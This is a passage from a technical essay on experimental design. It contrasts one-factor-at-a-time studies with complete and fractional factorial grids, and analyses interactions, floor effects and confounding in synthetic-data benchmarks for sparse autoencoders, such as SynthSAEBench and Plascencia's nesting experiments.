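In the spring manufacturing example, adding the separate effects of the two factors predicts 77 + 55.5 − 64 = 68.5% acceptable springs with the hotter oven and the higher quench temperature. The measured figure was 88.5%, so the error is 20 points, twice the interaction. This combination was the best of the four, and changing one factor at a time would have left it untested.

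With five factors, a one-at-a-time plan has six cells, just enough to estimate a baseline and five effects. It cannot also estimate the ten possible two-factor interactions. A complete grid has 32 cells, enough to estimate the baseline, the five main effects, the ten two-factor interactions and the 16 interactions among three or more factors.

So the claim about interactions holds for any plan that always returns to the same default. The claim matters more when the interactions are larger, but an experimenter using such a plan cannot measure them.

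### Runs needed for equal precision

Suppose that repeated runs of the same cell vary with variance $\sigma^2$. In a balanced two-level design with $N$ runs, half of the runs have a given factor at its upper level and half at its lower level. The factor's main effect is the difference between the two averages, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

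A balanced design of 16 runs, a suitably chosen half of the complete grid, estimates each of the five main effects with variance $\sigma^2/4$, because every run contributes to every main effect. In a one-at-a-time plan, each effect is a difference between two cells, so its variance with $r$ runs per cell is $2\sigma^2/r$. Matching the balanced design takes eight runs in each of six cells, or 48 in total. For $k$ factors, a one-at-a-time plan needs $(k+1)/2$ times as many runs as a balanced design with the same variance.

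When the noise is large, testing several factors in one experiment can decide whether the work is feasible. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression, which needed 632 participants to detect a small effect. Testing each component in a separate experiment of that size would need 4,424.

The one-at-a-time plan can use fewer than 48 runs if the default cell is run more often than the others, since all five comparisons use it. Twelve runs at the default and six in each of the other cells give the same variance with 42 runs, still more than two and a half times as many as the balanced design.

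The two designs also estimate different things, which is a more serious qualification. A main effect is an average over the levels of the other factors, while a one-at-a-time effect applies at the default. If the factors interact and only the default matters, averaging does not help. A one-at-a-time plan with 16 runs, six at the default and two in each other cell, estimates each effect at the default with variance $0.67\sigma^2$. Estimating the same effect from the balanced design requires adding or subtracting four interactions, each with its own error. This brings the variance to $1.25\sigma^2$, even if there are no interactions among three or more factors. Someone who will only use the default configuration is therefore better off changing one factor at a time.

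Precision is seldom a problem in tests on synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs with different random seeds at each setting of their main comparison, and for most SAE types the spread between seeds is too small to see on their plots. Dividing such a small $\sigma$ by two or three does not change any conclusions.

### The ball in the cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a well-known geometric version of the claim about unvisited combinations, written for people who build mathematical models and want to know which inputs matter. If each of $n$ factors has a range, the possible combinations fill an $n$-dimensional cube, with the default placed at the centre. Changing one factor to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner, so every point the experimenter visits lies within the largest ball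 that fits inside the cube.

The ball's share of the cube shrinks quickly. According to American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* (2011), the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions is its volume in $n-2$ dimensions multiplied by $2\pi/n$. The volume in three dimensions is $4\pi/3 \approx 4.19$, so in five dimensions it is $4.19 \times 2\pi/5 \approx 5.26$. The cube around it has sides of length 2 and a volume of $2^5 = 32$.

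| Factors | Ball's share of the cube | Distance from centre to corner, in half-widths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.2 |

The rest of the volume is near the corners, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. Saltelli (2016) concluded that a typical one-at-a-time analysis of ten factors leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and called this "total blindness" about what the model does when all its factors can vary.

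That goes too far. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that a one-at-a-time plan explores only a cross of lines through the centre of the ball. Those lines have no volume, but neither do the 32 corners that a two-level grid visits. No finite experiment fills a cube, so a plan should be judged by how well its results predict the response at untested points. If the effects are additive, the lines through the default are enough to predict every point in the cube, however many factors there are. Saltelli and colleagues require a linear model, which is stricter than necessary. Curved effects can be predicted too, if the experimenter runs enough levels along each line and the curve is the same at all levels of the other factors.

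The geometric objection is therefore part of the one about interactions. It shows how much depends on the assumption that effects add up, because most of the cube is far from any point that could be used to check it. In practice, researchers make this assumption with little support. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% changed one factor at a time, while only 7% used a clearly linear model. They accept one-at-a-time plans that are repeated from many starting points, because differences in a factor's effect between those points can reveal an interaction.

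### When changing one factor at a time wins

The best defence of varying one factor at a time comes from engineering. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, studied an *adaptive* plan, in which the experimenter keeps every change that improves the response and reverses the rest. The experimenter therefore tests each new factor at the best settings found so far rather than at the original default.

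The springs show why this can work. Starting from the cooler oven and the lower quench temperature, the experimenter heats the oven, sees 77% instead of 64%, and keeps the change. Raising the quench temperature then gives 88.5%. The experimenter has reached the best cell in three runs by using an interaction without estimating it. This result is partly luck, because an experimenter who began with the quench temperature would see 55.5%, reverse the change, heat the oven and stop at 77%. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) proposed running several adaptive plans from different starting points and combining their conclusions, which would reduce the dependence on luck.

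Frey and colleagues tested the adaptive plan on 66 responses from 27 published full factorial experiments, on subjects from lamp manufacture to steel welding. A full factorial contains every cell, so they could look up what any smaller plan would have found. They compared adaptive plans with orthogonal arrays, which are small balanced designs with about the same number of runs, and added random error of different sizes. In the table, 0 is the average of all cells and 100 is the best cell. The strength of interactions is the share of the variation between cells that main effects do not explain.

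| Strength of interactions | Responses | No random error: adaptive / array | Error as large as the factor effects: adaptive / array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 19 | 100 / 99 | 69 / 75 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 16 | 96 / 90 | 64 / 70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 10 | 86 / 67 | 56 / 50 |
| Above 0.5 | 21 | 80 / 39 | 59 / 35 |

Adaptive plans tended to do better than the array when random error was less than about a quarter of the factor effects, or when interactions accounted for more than about a quarter of the variation. Strong interactions favour adaptive plans, even though these plans cannot estimate them, because the array chooses each factor's level by its average effect, and with so few runs, interactions distort that average. In an experiment on spraying alumina coatings, the published table of 16 cells shows that more frequent detonations raised porosity, which is undesirable, by 1.6 percentage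 points on average. At the best settings of the other three factors, however, they lowered it from 2.13% to 1.02%, the best result in the experiment. Because average effects determined the array's choice, it never reached that cell. The adaptive plan reached it in only some orders, but with no random error it achieved about 90% of the possible improvement on average, compared with the array's 75%.

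Unlike Box's selected cases, the same data give a rough idea of how common interactions are. In 31 of the 66 responses, interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation. That count is probably too high, because Frey and colleagues counted any random error left in the published cell averages as interaction. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the engineers' claim that interactions do not matter.

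These results don't count against a complete grid. The competing designs were the smallest available arrays, whereas a complete grid tests every combination and so, without random error, always finds the best one. None of the experiments had more than six factors, and success meant improving the response, whether or not anyone learned why it improved.

This describes fairly well someone who tunes an SAE's own settings on fixed data, with a budget of six or seven runs and little noise between seeds. A study of data properties is different because it aims to learn how the score depends on superposition, not to find the level of superposition that gives the best score. For that aim, an adaptive plan has the same gaps as any other one-at-a-time plan.

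### Six slices through one benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their five SAE types on altered versions of SynthSAEBench-16k. They changed one setting at a time and trained the SAEs with an L0 of 25, except in the test of firing probabilities.

| Setting | Default | Tested | SAE's L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (superposition) | 768 | 256 to 1,536 | 25 |
| Correlation scale | 0.1 | 0 to 0.25 | 25 |
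| Correlation rank | 25 | 1 to 100, at scale 0.075 | 25 |
| Firing probabilities | As published | All reduced by a common multiplier | 25 × the multiplier |
| Standard deviation of strengths | Differs between features, typically 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 10, the same for all features | 25 |
| Trees | 4 children per node, depth 3 | 2 children per node, depth 6 | 25 |

In the superposition test, they also used a stated rule to increase the amount of training with the number of dimensions, from about 103 million samples at 256 dimensions to 303 million at 1,536.

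Correlation had small effects. A higher scale increased explained variance for most SAE types and slightly reduced F1, while the rank made practically no difference. High magnitude noise reduced both explained variance and F1 for every type. The deeper trees did not change the order of the SAE types. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the overall pattern is stable, with Matryoshka SAEs having the best MCC and F1 and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. The one exception they report is at high magnitude noise, where the standard L1 type has the best MCC.

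The evidence supports this along the lines they tested, which all pass through or close to one cell, the default. The test of correlation rank misses the default slightly because it used a scale of 0.075, and the test of magnitude noise misses it because it gives every feature the same standard deviation. The default is also far from the centre of some ranges. Magnitude noise goes from near its default up to 10, about twice the average strength of a feature, and firing probabilities only go down from their default. The cell with the most noise and the lowest firing probabilities is therefore further from any tested cell than the picture of a ball in a cube suggests.

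A ranking that survives each change separately can fail when the changes occur together, even if no factors interact. In a hypothetical example, one SAE type leads another by 0.10 in F1 on the default data, and each of five changes to the data reduces the lead by 0.03. Each slice still shows a lead of 0.07, but with all five changes the lead is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the other type wins. Checking for this needs no new runs, because the losses in the lead for each pair of SAE types can be added up over the existing slices. If the sum doesn't exceed the default lead, only interactions can reverse the ranking.

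Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that correlation has a weak effect because superposition noise and hierarchy probably overshadow it. If the factors interact in this way, correlation should matter more in data with many dimensions and no trees, and its weak effect would be specific to the default configuration. But they varied correlation only with superposition and hierarchy at their defaults, so their results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that correlation of this strength never matters much.

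Another factor is the SAE's L0, which they held at 25 in five of the six tests. They chose that value because it seemed to suit most SAE types on the default data. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 in the main comparison, but only on the default data. If some SAE type needs a different L0 in a narrower space or with noisier strengths, its scores under those conditions are lower than they would be with a suitable L0.

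A complete two-level grid over all six settings would have 64 cells. With five SAE types per cell and the published training time of 15 to 20 minutes, that is 320 trainings and roughly 80 to 110 hours on one H100 GPU, not counting longer training in wider spaces. Leaving out correlation rank would halve the total. This is a modest amount of compute for a benchmark that others will use to choose between SAE types, though a grid with only two levels per setting would miss any nonlinear effects between those levels.

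An adaptive plan is another option that needs fewer cells. It starts from the default data, changes each property in turn, and keeps every change that reduces the leading SAE type's margin. With six properties this takes seven cells, and the noise between seeds is small. Frey and colleagues found that adaptive plans work best under these conditions. A reversal would disprove the claim that the ranking is stable. Finding no reversal would be weaker evidence for stability, because which cells are tested depends on the order of the changes.

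### Ten cells first, then all 165

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran slices and then a complete grid on the same three factors, so we can compare the two. The experiment follows a detailed specification from a research agenda by Lionel Levine on when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges them.

The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The features form 128 pairs, and a chosen share of the pairs is *nested*, meaning that one feature is the parent and the other its child. The factors are:

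- the share of nested pairs, at eleven values from 0 to 1;
- the weight $\lambda$ of the L1 penalty, at five values from 0.0001 to 0.01;
- the dictionary size, meaning the number of latents, at 128, 256 and 512.

That makes 11 × 5 × 3 = 165 cells, each with 20 standard L1 SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values. An SAE counts as having recovered the features only if each of the 256 has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. The *matched fraction*, a less demanding measure, is the share of features that meet this criterion. A latent counts as a merge if it lies very close to a positive combination of two features without being close to either. Levine's agenda proves that the best possible solution for a single nested pair does contain a merge, with one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child together.

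The specification calls for every training step to use all 262,144 training samples, which is slow. A cell with 256 latents took 10.2 hours, and Plascencia ran only ten cells (200 SAEs) this way. Nine of them form a cross, with all five penalties tested at half of the pairs nested and five shares of nested pairs tested at the highest penalty. The tenth has 512 latents.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Together they matched 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.42%. Yet they reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with 10 to 28 times the density of active units in the true data. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues had a similar outcome.

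Plascencia concluded from the ten cells that nesting has almost no effect. These are the five cells behind that conclusion, all with 256 latents and $\lambda = 0.01$:

| Share of pairs nested | Matched fraction | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.580 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.584 |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.538 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.473 |

The matched fraction could not have shown harm from nesting here, because it was already zero without nesting. This is a *floor effect*. When a response is already at its minimum, no factor can lower it further, so a harmful factor looks harmless. A floor can also produce an interaction by itself, as the upper limit of a score can. Of the five penalties in the cross, $\lambda = 0.01$ was a particularly bad choice for this row, because alignment peaked at the next lower value.

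The median best cosine had room to fall, and it dropped from 0.580 to 0.473. This score is the median, over features, of each feature's cosine with its closest latent. By calculation, 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would score about 0.34, so the drop removes almost half of the SAEs' advantage over chance. Plascencia describes it as a mild decline. Nesting itself may not have caused the drop, because nested children also fire much more rarely than other features.

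The complete grid became practical when Plascencia switched to the usual way of training SAEs, with a random batch of 4,096 samples per step. On one cell, this was 64 times faster and reached about the same median cosine (0.739, compared with 0.727 before). All 165 cells, with 3,300 SAEs, then took 29.5 GPU-hours. The first ten cells had taken about 109 GPU-hours, according to the published times.

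Again there were no recoveries and no merges. The 1,100 SAEs with 128 latents could not have recovered 256 features, so only the other 2,200 test recovery. By the bound Plascencia gives, twenty failures in one cell are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% in that cell, but the same result in every cell makes recovery across a sizeable region of the grid very unlikely.

The highest matched fraction in the grid was 0.046, with no nesting, 512 latents and $\lambda = 0.001$. With every pair nested, the highest was 0.045. Both correspond to about 12 of the 256 features. This is much better evidence than the row of zeros, because nesting could have reduced the matches to zero and did not. The grid therefore confirmed what the slices had only weakly supported about nesting. Plascencia notes that similar peaks do not show that nesting is irrelevant to every measure of alignment, and the median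 cosines above give reason for that caution.

The grid also showed that the benefit of a larger dictionary depends on the penalty. Among the first ten cells, doubling the latents from 256 to 512 had raised the matched fraction from 0.001 to 0.036, at one penalty and one share of nested pairs. In the grid, the matched features are concentrated in cells that combine 512 latents with a moderate penalty. A plan with a single 512-latent cell could not have revealed this interaction.

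Plascencia checked for under-training in only one cell, where half of the pairs were nested. Doubling the number of training steps there barely changed the median cosine (0.727 to 0.729). In Bal's control, however, short training was harmful only when features were rare. Under-training is therefore most likely in the cell with every pair nested, which has twice as many rare children, and the longer run is weaker evidence against it there than in the cell tested.

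Running a complete grid took little compute here, but it may not have been the best use of the next 29.5 hours. Box describes chemists and engineers who planned huge factorial experiments over every factor and range they thought relevant, then abandoned the plan after a few runs because they realised they should be using much higher temperatures and pressures. There was a similar sign in Plascencia's first ten cells, where recovery was close to zero everywhere and more latents helped. Someone free to change the specification could have moved to larger dictionaries or sparser data until the SAEs recovered a good share of the features, and varied nesting there. The grid shows that nesting makes little difference to how many features an SAE matches when it matches at most 5% of them. It has no cells where an SAE can match most of the features, so we can't tell from it whether nesting does harm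 in that case.

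## When changing one setting changes several data properties

Adding cells where SAEs succeed would not settle whether nesting reduces recovery, because in Plascencia's generator a feature that becomes nested also becomes 32 times rarer. If recovery fell as the share of nested pairs rose, either nesting or rarity could be the cause. This problem is called *confounding*. One setting changes several properties of the data, so we cannot separate their effects.

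### Why a complete grid does not help

Confounding differs from interaction, which concerns how two effects combine. Confounded properties can be inseparable even when their effects are additive. Confounding also differs from aliasing, in which two effects look the same only because of which cells the experimenter ran, so running the missing cells separates them. Many statistics textbooks call aliasing "confounding" too, although the two problems have different remedies.

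Suppose that a score $f(u, v)$ depends on two properties of the data, and that one setting moves them together from $(u_0, v_0)$ to $(u_1, v_1)$. The experiment measures the sum of two effects:

$$f(u_1, v_1) - f(u_0, v_0) = \left[f(u_1, v_0) - f(u_0, v_0)\right] + \left[f(u_1, v_1) - f(u_1, v_0)\right].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing $u$ alone, and the second is the effect of then changing $v$. Both contain $f(u_1, v_0)$, a combination that no level of the setting produces. Adding levels, seeds or factors does not produce it either. A complete grid over badly defined factors can therefore estimate every interaction between the settings precisely and still not show which property caused an effect. If the two effects have opposite signs, they can also cancel, making a harmful property look harmless.

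### Nesting a feature also makes it rare

For every feature, Plascencia's generator makes an independent draw that succeeds with probability 1/32. An ordinary feature fires whenever its own draw succeeds. A nested child also needs its parent's draw to succeed, so its rate drops to 1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1,024. When $q$ of the 128 pairs are nested, the average share of the 256 features active in a sample is

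$$d_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{256}\left(\frac{256 - q}{32} + \frac{q}{1024}\right).$$

This share falls from 0.031 with no nesting to 0.016 with every pair nested, which takes the data's L0 from 8 to about 4.1.

Counting how one pair fires in 1,024 typical samples shows what the setting does.

| | Parent alone | Child alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Nested pair | 31 | 0 | 1 |

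Nesting removes the child's firings that occur without the parent, which are 31 out of every 32, and leaves the number of joint firings unchanged. In the fixed training set of 262,144 samples, an ordinary feature appears about 8,192 times and a nested child about 256 times. If a method recovers the child poorly, the cause could therefore be the child's dependence on the parent or too few examples.

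The third change, a lower L0, probably helps by reducing interference. With strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2, the interference formula shows its variance falling from 0.29 to 0.15 when every pair is nested. A small net effect of nesting could therefore hide a loss from rarity or dependence offset by a gain from reduced interference. Plascencia recognises most of this, writing that "dependence and rarity remain confounded", and plans controls with matched frequencies.

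### Deeper trees contain more of the features

SynthSAEBench has a similar problem in its test of deeper hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of trees at 128 but changed both their branching and their depth. A tree with $b$ children per node and depth $d$ contains

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

features. Applying this to both shapes shows how much else changed.

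| | Default trees | Deeper trees |
|---|---|---|
| Children per node | 4 | 2 |
| Depth | 3 | 6 |
| Features per tree | 85 | 127 |
| Share of all features inside trees | 66% | 99% |
| Share of all features that have children | 16% | 49% |
| Siblings competing with each child | 3 | 1 |

The share of features that have children may matter most, because absorption affects parents' latents and the deeper version has three times as many parents. A fall in F1 would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of depth itself.

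The published conclusion that the SAE types keep the same general order holds for this particular change of data. Depth could still affect the ranking, because an effect of having fewer siblings could cancel out an effect of depth.

Reducing the number of trees to 86 would fix the most obvious fault. The trees would hold 10,922 features, close to the default's 10,880, but depth and branching would still change together. With four children per node, a tree of depth six has 5,461 features, so only two such trees would fit into the same share of the data. A single equation links the number of trees, the branching, the depth and the share of features inside trees, so changing one of them changes at least one other. The experimenter has to choose which other quantity to change, preferably one that is unlikely to affect the score.

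### More magnitude noise means fewer firings

Raising the magnitude noise also makes features fire less often, because the generator sets negative strengths to zero. A feature with strength zero adds nothing to the activation, so in effect it has not fired. For strengths with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this happens with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is practically zero at the default noise level, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation as high as 10. I calculated the following figures from their published equation, using a mean of 4.5, the middle of the default range.

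| Standard deviation set | Firings that become zero | Mean strength of the rest | Standard deviation of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 18% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 33% | 9.9 | 6.9 |

At the highest setting, about a third of the firings disappear, and the strength of the remaining ones more than doubles on average.

The losses accumulate down the trees because a child can fire only if its parent's strength is above zero. A feature at depth three keeps a firing only if its own draw and its three ancestors' draws are all positive. The probability of this is $0.67^4 \approx 0.21$, so the feature keeps about a fifth of its original firings.

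A feature also gains some firings, because the generator applies the hierarchy to the list of strengths, where a sibling with strength zero looks the same as one that never fired and so no longer competes. A level-by-level estimate from the published firing rates and formulas, ignoring the weak correlations, suggests that a typical feature at depth three fires a little more than half as often as before and that the data's L0 falls from 34 to about 21. If zeroed siblings still competed, L0 would fall to about 16.

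Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the SAE's L0 at 25 despite these lost firings, so the SAEs at the highest noise level had more active latents than the data had active features. The SAE's L0 can matter a good deal, even on the default data. In the results they publish with the benchmark, lowering it from 25 to 20 raises BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82 but lowers Matryoshka's from 0.88 to 0.86.

Weak firings probably explain part of the drop in F1 at high noise, but an unsuitable L0 could contribute, and more in some SAE types than in others. An unsuitable L0 could also explain part of the standard L1 type's lead in MCC at this noise level.

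### Whether F1 counts the lost firings

If F1 counts the lost firings as real, part of the drop is an artefact, because no SAE can detect a feature with strength zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that a true feature fires when its indicator $z_i$ is 1. The generator draws that indicator before it sets any strength to zero, so their definition, taken literally, includes the lost firings.

The literal reading cannot be right, because it would also include children whose parents are absent. In the earlier example, the generator selects a child on 13% of samples, but the child fires on only 2.1% after gating and exclusion. Under the literal reading, even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 16% and an F1 of 0.28 on that child. Most of the frequent features in the benchmark are children, yet Matryoshka averages 0.88 on the default data and supervised classifiers average 0.974. The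 score must therefore use the features that remain active after gating and exclusion.

The library's documentation supports the same conclusion. In Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the hierarchy function takes and returns strengths, and an example treats a feature as active when its strength is above zero. F1 therefore very probably treats a lost firing as absent. That removes one possible artefact, but firing rates, average strength and L0 still change.

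### The number of dimensions also changes the SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions, which also changes the size of the SAE. With 4,096 latents, the encoder and decoder together have about 2.1 million weights at 256 dimensions and 12.6 million at 1,536. Because larger SAEs need more training, the SAEs trained at the highest superposition got about a third as many samples as those trained at the lowest.

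A smaller change affects only the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The number of latents their auxiliary loss can revive at once is at most half the number of dimensions, so this limit rises from 128 to 768.

It is unclear what "everything else equal" should mean here. Keeping the number of samples constant equalises the amount of training, while scaling it tries to equalise how well trained the SAEs are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled the number of samples in their paper, but the example code for the same sweep in the benchmark's documentation uses 200 million samples throughout. Under-training of the kind in Bal's control is unlikely in either case, because even a feature that fires on 0.05% of samples appears more than 50,000 times in the shortest run. A few extra runs of the narrowest setting with the longest training would check this.

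An experimenter could also separate SAE size from superposition by generating the feature directions in 256 dimensions and then placing that space inside a 768-dimensional one. The features would overlap exactly as they do at 256 dimensions, but the SAE would have its usual size and could train for its usual 200 million samples.

Reducing the number of dimensions can make features overlap more, but it also makes data easier to reconstruct from a fixed number of directions. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as the dimensions decreased, while their MCC and F1 got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plausibly conclude that these SAEs exploit the overlap between features. However, 25 directions cover about 10% of a space with 256 dimensions and only 1.6% of one with 1,536, so picking the best 25 of 4,096 directions should reconstruct almost anything better in the smaller space,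 even if the true features do not overlap. Testing the SAEs on 256 perpendicular features in 256 dimensions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Compensating for lost frequency

The most direct remedy for rarity is the correction that SynthSAEBench applies by default, which raises a child's sampling probability in advance. For a child with intended rate $p_i$, a parent with rate $p_P$ and mutually exclusive siblings with rates $p_j$, the sampling probability is

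$$\tilde{p}_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p_i}{p_P}\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\right)\right).$$

If features are independent and siblings do not exclude each other, the fraction $p_i/p_P$ is enough. The bracket corrects for exclusion only approximately, partly because it does not account for how several levels of hierarchy and exclusion combine. Even so, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that compensation brought the actual rates much closer to the intended ones.

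Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible, especially with mutually exclusive children. If only one child can fire at a time, the children's combined firing rate cannot exceed their parent's. For example, four children could not each fire at 40% of their parent's rate, because their combined rate would be 160% of the parent's.

The default data contain many families like this. If the frequency curve is a power law rescaled linearly between its published endpoints, the intended firing rates of all 16,384 features add up to an expected L0 of about 59. The actual L0 is 34, so overall, features fire only about 58% as often as intended. The firing probabilities in the configuration therefore describe the SAEs' training data poorly. This does not invalidate comparisons between SAE types on the default data, since every type receives the same samples.

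Decode Research adds that compensation probably makes sense only with Zipfian frequencies, in which some features are much more common than others. In Plascencia's generator, for example, all features start with a rate of 1/32, so a fully compensated child would have to fire every time its parent did, and the two would always appear together.

### Matching frequencies in a control

A *matched-frequency control* takes the opposite approach. It leaves the nested child rare and compares it with a feature that is equally rare but fires independently. In Plascencia's generator, this means crossing dependence with the child's rate, for example in these four cells with all 128 pairs treated alike:

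| Child's firing rate | Child independent of parent | Child fires only with parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | Data L0 = 6 | Data L0 = 6 |
| 1/1,024 | Data L0 = 4.1 | Data L0 = 4.1 |

The difference between the two columns gives the effect of dependence, with the child's rate and the data's L0 held constant. The difference between the rows in the left-hand column gives the effect of rarity without dependence. The upper rate is 1/64 because at 1/32 the dependent child would be present whenever its parent is.

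This design still has some confounding. Rarer children lower the data's L0, so the rows also differ in interference. In the right-hand column, the child accompanies half of the parent's firings at the higher rate but only one in 32 at the lower. This is unavoidable while the parent's rate stays fixed, because a child that never fires alone accompanies its parent on a share $p_i/p_P$ of the parent's firings. The question about nesting depends on the comparison across columns, which is unconfounded in both rows.

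Four cells should take less than an hour, since Plascencia's faster training method took under 11 minutes per cell on average, including all 20 SAEs. It is harder to choose a dictionary size and penalty at which SAEs recover a reasonable fraction of the features. If they don't, recovery could again be close to zero in all four cells.

Magnitude noise needs a different kind of matching. Drawing strengths from a distribution that is always positive, such as the log-normal, would let the experimenter change the spread while keeping the mean and the firing rates fixed. With the existing generator, a standard deviation of 2 or less loses only about 1% of firings per level. Testing only that range would avoid most of the problem, but the results wouldn't cover stronger noise.

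### Setting and reporting measured levels

These remedies are easier to plan if the experimenter defines each factor as a measured property of the data, rather than as a configuration such as "depth six", and then looks for settings that produce the desired levels. Such properties include the average share of a parent's firings that a child accompanies, the standard deviation of strengths among active features, and data L0. The experimenter can measure all of these on a large sample before training any SAE, because the generator records which features fired and how strongly.

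A published table could then list the achieved levels next to the nominal ones. For SynthSAEBench, even a single achieved property is useful to know. In the table, the first data L0 value is the published figure, and the others are estimates from the published formulas.

| Data | Data L0 | SAE's L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34 | 25 |
| All firing probabilities halved | 17 | 12.5 |
| Deeper trees | about 40 | 25 |
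| Standard deviation of strengths at 10 | about 21 | 25 |
| 256 dimensions | 34 | 25 |

Of these changes, halving the firing probabilities has the fewest side effects. The compensation formula depends only on ratios between rates, so each child still fires in the same share of its parent's firings, and the ratio of the SAE's L0 to the data's L0 stays the same. Using deeper trees has the unintended effect of raising L0 by about a sixth.

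Measuring the properties does not separate their effects if they rise and fall together in every cell. For example, a regression on child frequency and dependence would fail on Plascencia's existing grid because both depend on the share of nested pairs. The regression needs some cells in which one property changes without the other, and the achieved levels show whether such cells exist.

### When bundled properties are acceptable

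Properties that change together in a generator may also go together in real data. For example, the concept "golden retriever" cannot be more common than "dog", and a specific concept will usually be rarer than a general one. An SAE trained on a language model will have to recover features that are both nested and rare, so one could argue that separating these properties creates artificial cases of little practical interest.

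Some evidence suggests that making synthetic data realistic depends on getting several properties right together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built artificial activations from SAE latents and tested how sensitive GPT-2 was to changes in them. The artificial activations closely resembled real ones when both the sparsity of the latents and the cosine similarity between them were controlled, which required measuring and controlling the two properties separately. This result is about the model's response and is not direct evidence of whether an SAE would recover the features.

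The objection is sound when the goal is prediction. Someone who only wants to know how an SAE will perform on data where nesting and rarity occur together should test them together. But the proportions also have to be right, because an effect measured for one combination may not hold for another. A nested child accompanies one in 32 of its parent's firings in Plascencia's data and typically about one in four in SynthSAEBench. Both proportions satisfy the rule that a child cannot be more common than its parent, and the right proportion for a real model is unknown.

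Properties that change together are a more serious problem for anyone trying to improve SAEs. If dependence between features causes poor recovery, it is sensible to try an SAE designed for hierarchies, such as Matryoshka. If rarity causes it, more training data or more frequent sampling of rare features might help more. An experiment that always changes both properties cannot help researchers choose between these remedies, even if its data closely resemble those of a real model.

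## Fractional designs: fewer runs and what they leave ambiguous

Separating nesting from rarity, or a tree's depth from its branching, adds factors to an experiment, which can make the complete grid too large to run. A *fractional factorial* design runs only a chosen part of the grid, often a half or a quarter, but the experimenter then can't tell certain effects apart. The choice of cells determines which effects those are, so the experimenter can decide in advance which ambiguities to accept.

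Suppose the engineers in the spring example had run only two of the four cells, the one with both temperatures low (64% acceptable springs) and the one with both high (88.5%). The difference is 24.5 points, which is the sum of the two main effects in the full table, 23 + 1.5. The engineers couldn't tell from these two runs how to divide the 24.5 points between the effects, because the oven and quench temperatures changed together. The two main effects are therefore *aliased*. The other two cells differ by 77 − 55.5 = 21.5 points, which is 23 − 1.5. With all four cells, the engineers could recover 23 as the average of 24.5 and 21.5, and 1.5 as half the difference between them.

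This fraction is a poor choice because it mixes the two effects of most interest. A good fraction mixes each important effect with one that is likely to be small.

### Building a half fraction of five factors

Five factors, A to E, with two levels each give 32 cells. One way to choose 16 of them is to write the two levels as −1 and +1, list all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and set E in each one to the product of the other four. This rule, E = ABCD, is the design's *generator*. The table gives the resulting level of E.

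| | C−, D− | C+, D− | C−, D+ | C+, D+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A−, B− | + | − | − | + |
| A+, B− | − | + | + | − |
| A−, B+ | − | + | + | − |
| A+, B+ | + | − | − | + |

Each factor is at its high level in eight of the 16 runs, and every pair of factors takes each of its four combinations of levels in four runs.

Multiplying a column of −1s and +1s by itself gives a column of +1s, written $I$. Multiplying both sides of the generator by E therefore gives

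$$I = ABCDE.$$

The chapter *Fractional factorial designs* calls this the *defining relation*, because knowing which effects are aliased with the mean is enough to define the whole fraction. Multiplying it by any effect gives that effect's alias. For example, A × ABCDE = BCDE because the two As cancel, and AB × ABCDE = CDE. The mean and the 31 effects of the complete grid collapse into 16 pairs:

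| Effect | Alias | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Five-factor interaction | 1 |
| Main effect, such as A | Interaction of the other four factors, BCDE | 5 |
| Two-factor interaction, such as AB | Interaction of the other three factors, CDE | 10 |

Comparing the runs at A+ with those at A− then estimates A + BCDE. The generator E = −ABCD would select the other 16 cells, and the same comparison would estimate A − BCDE.

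### Resolution

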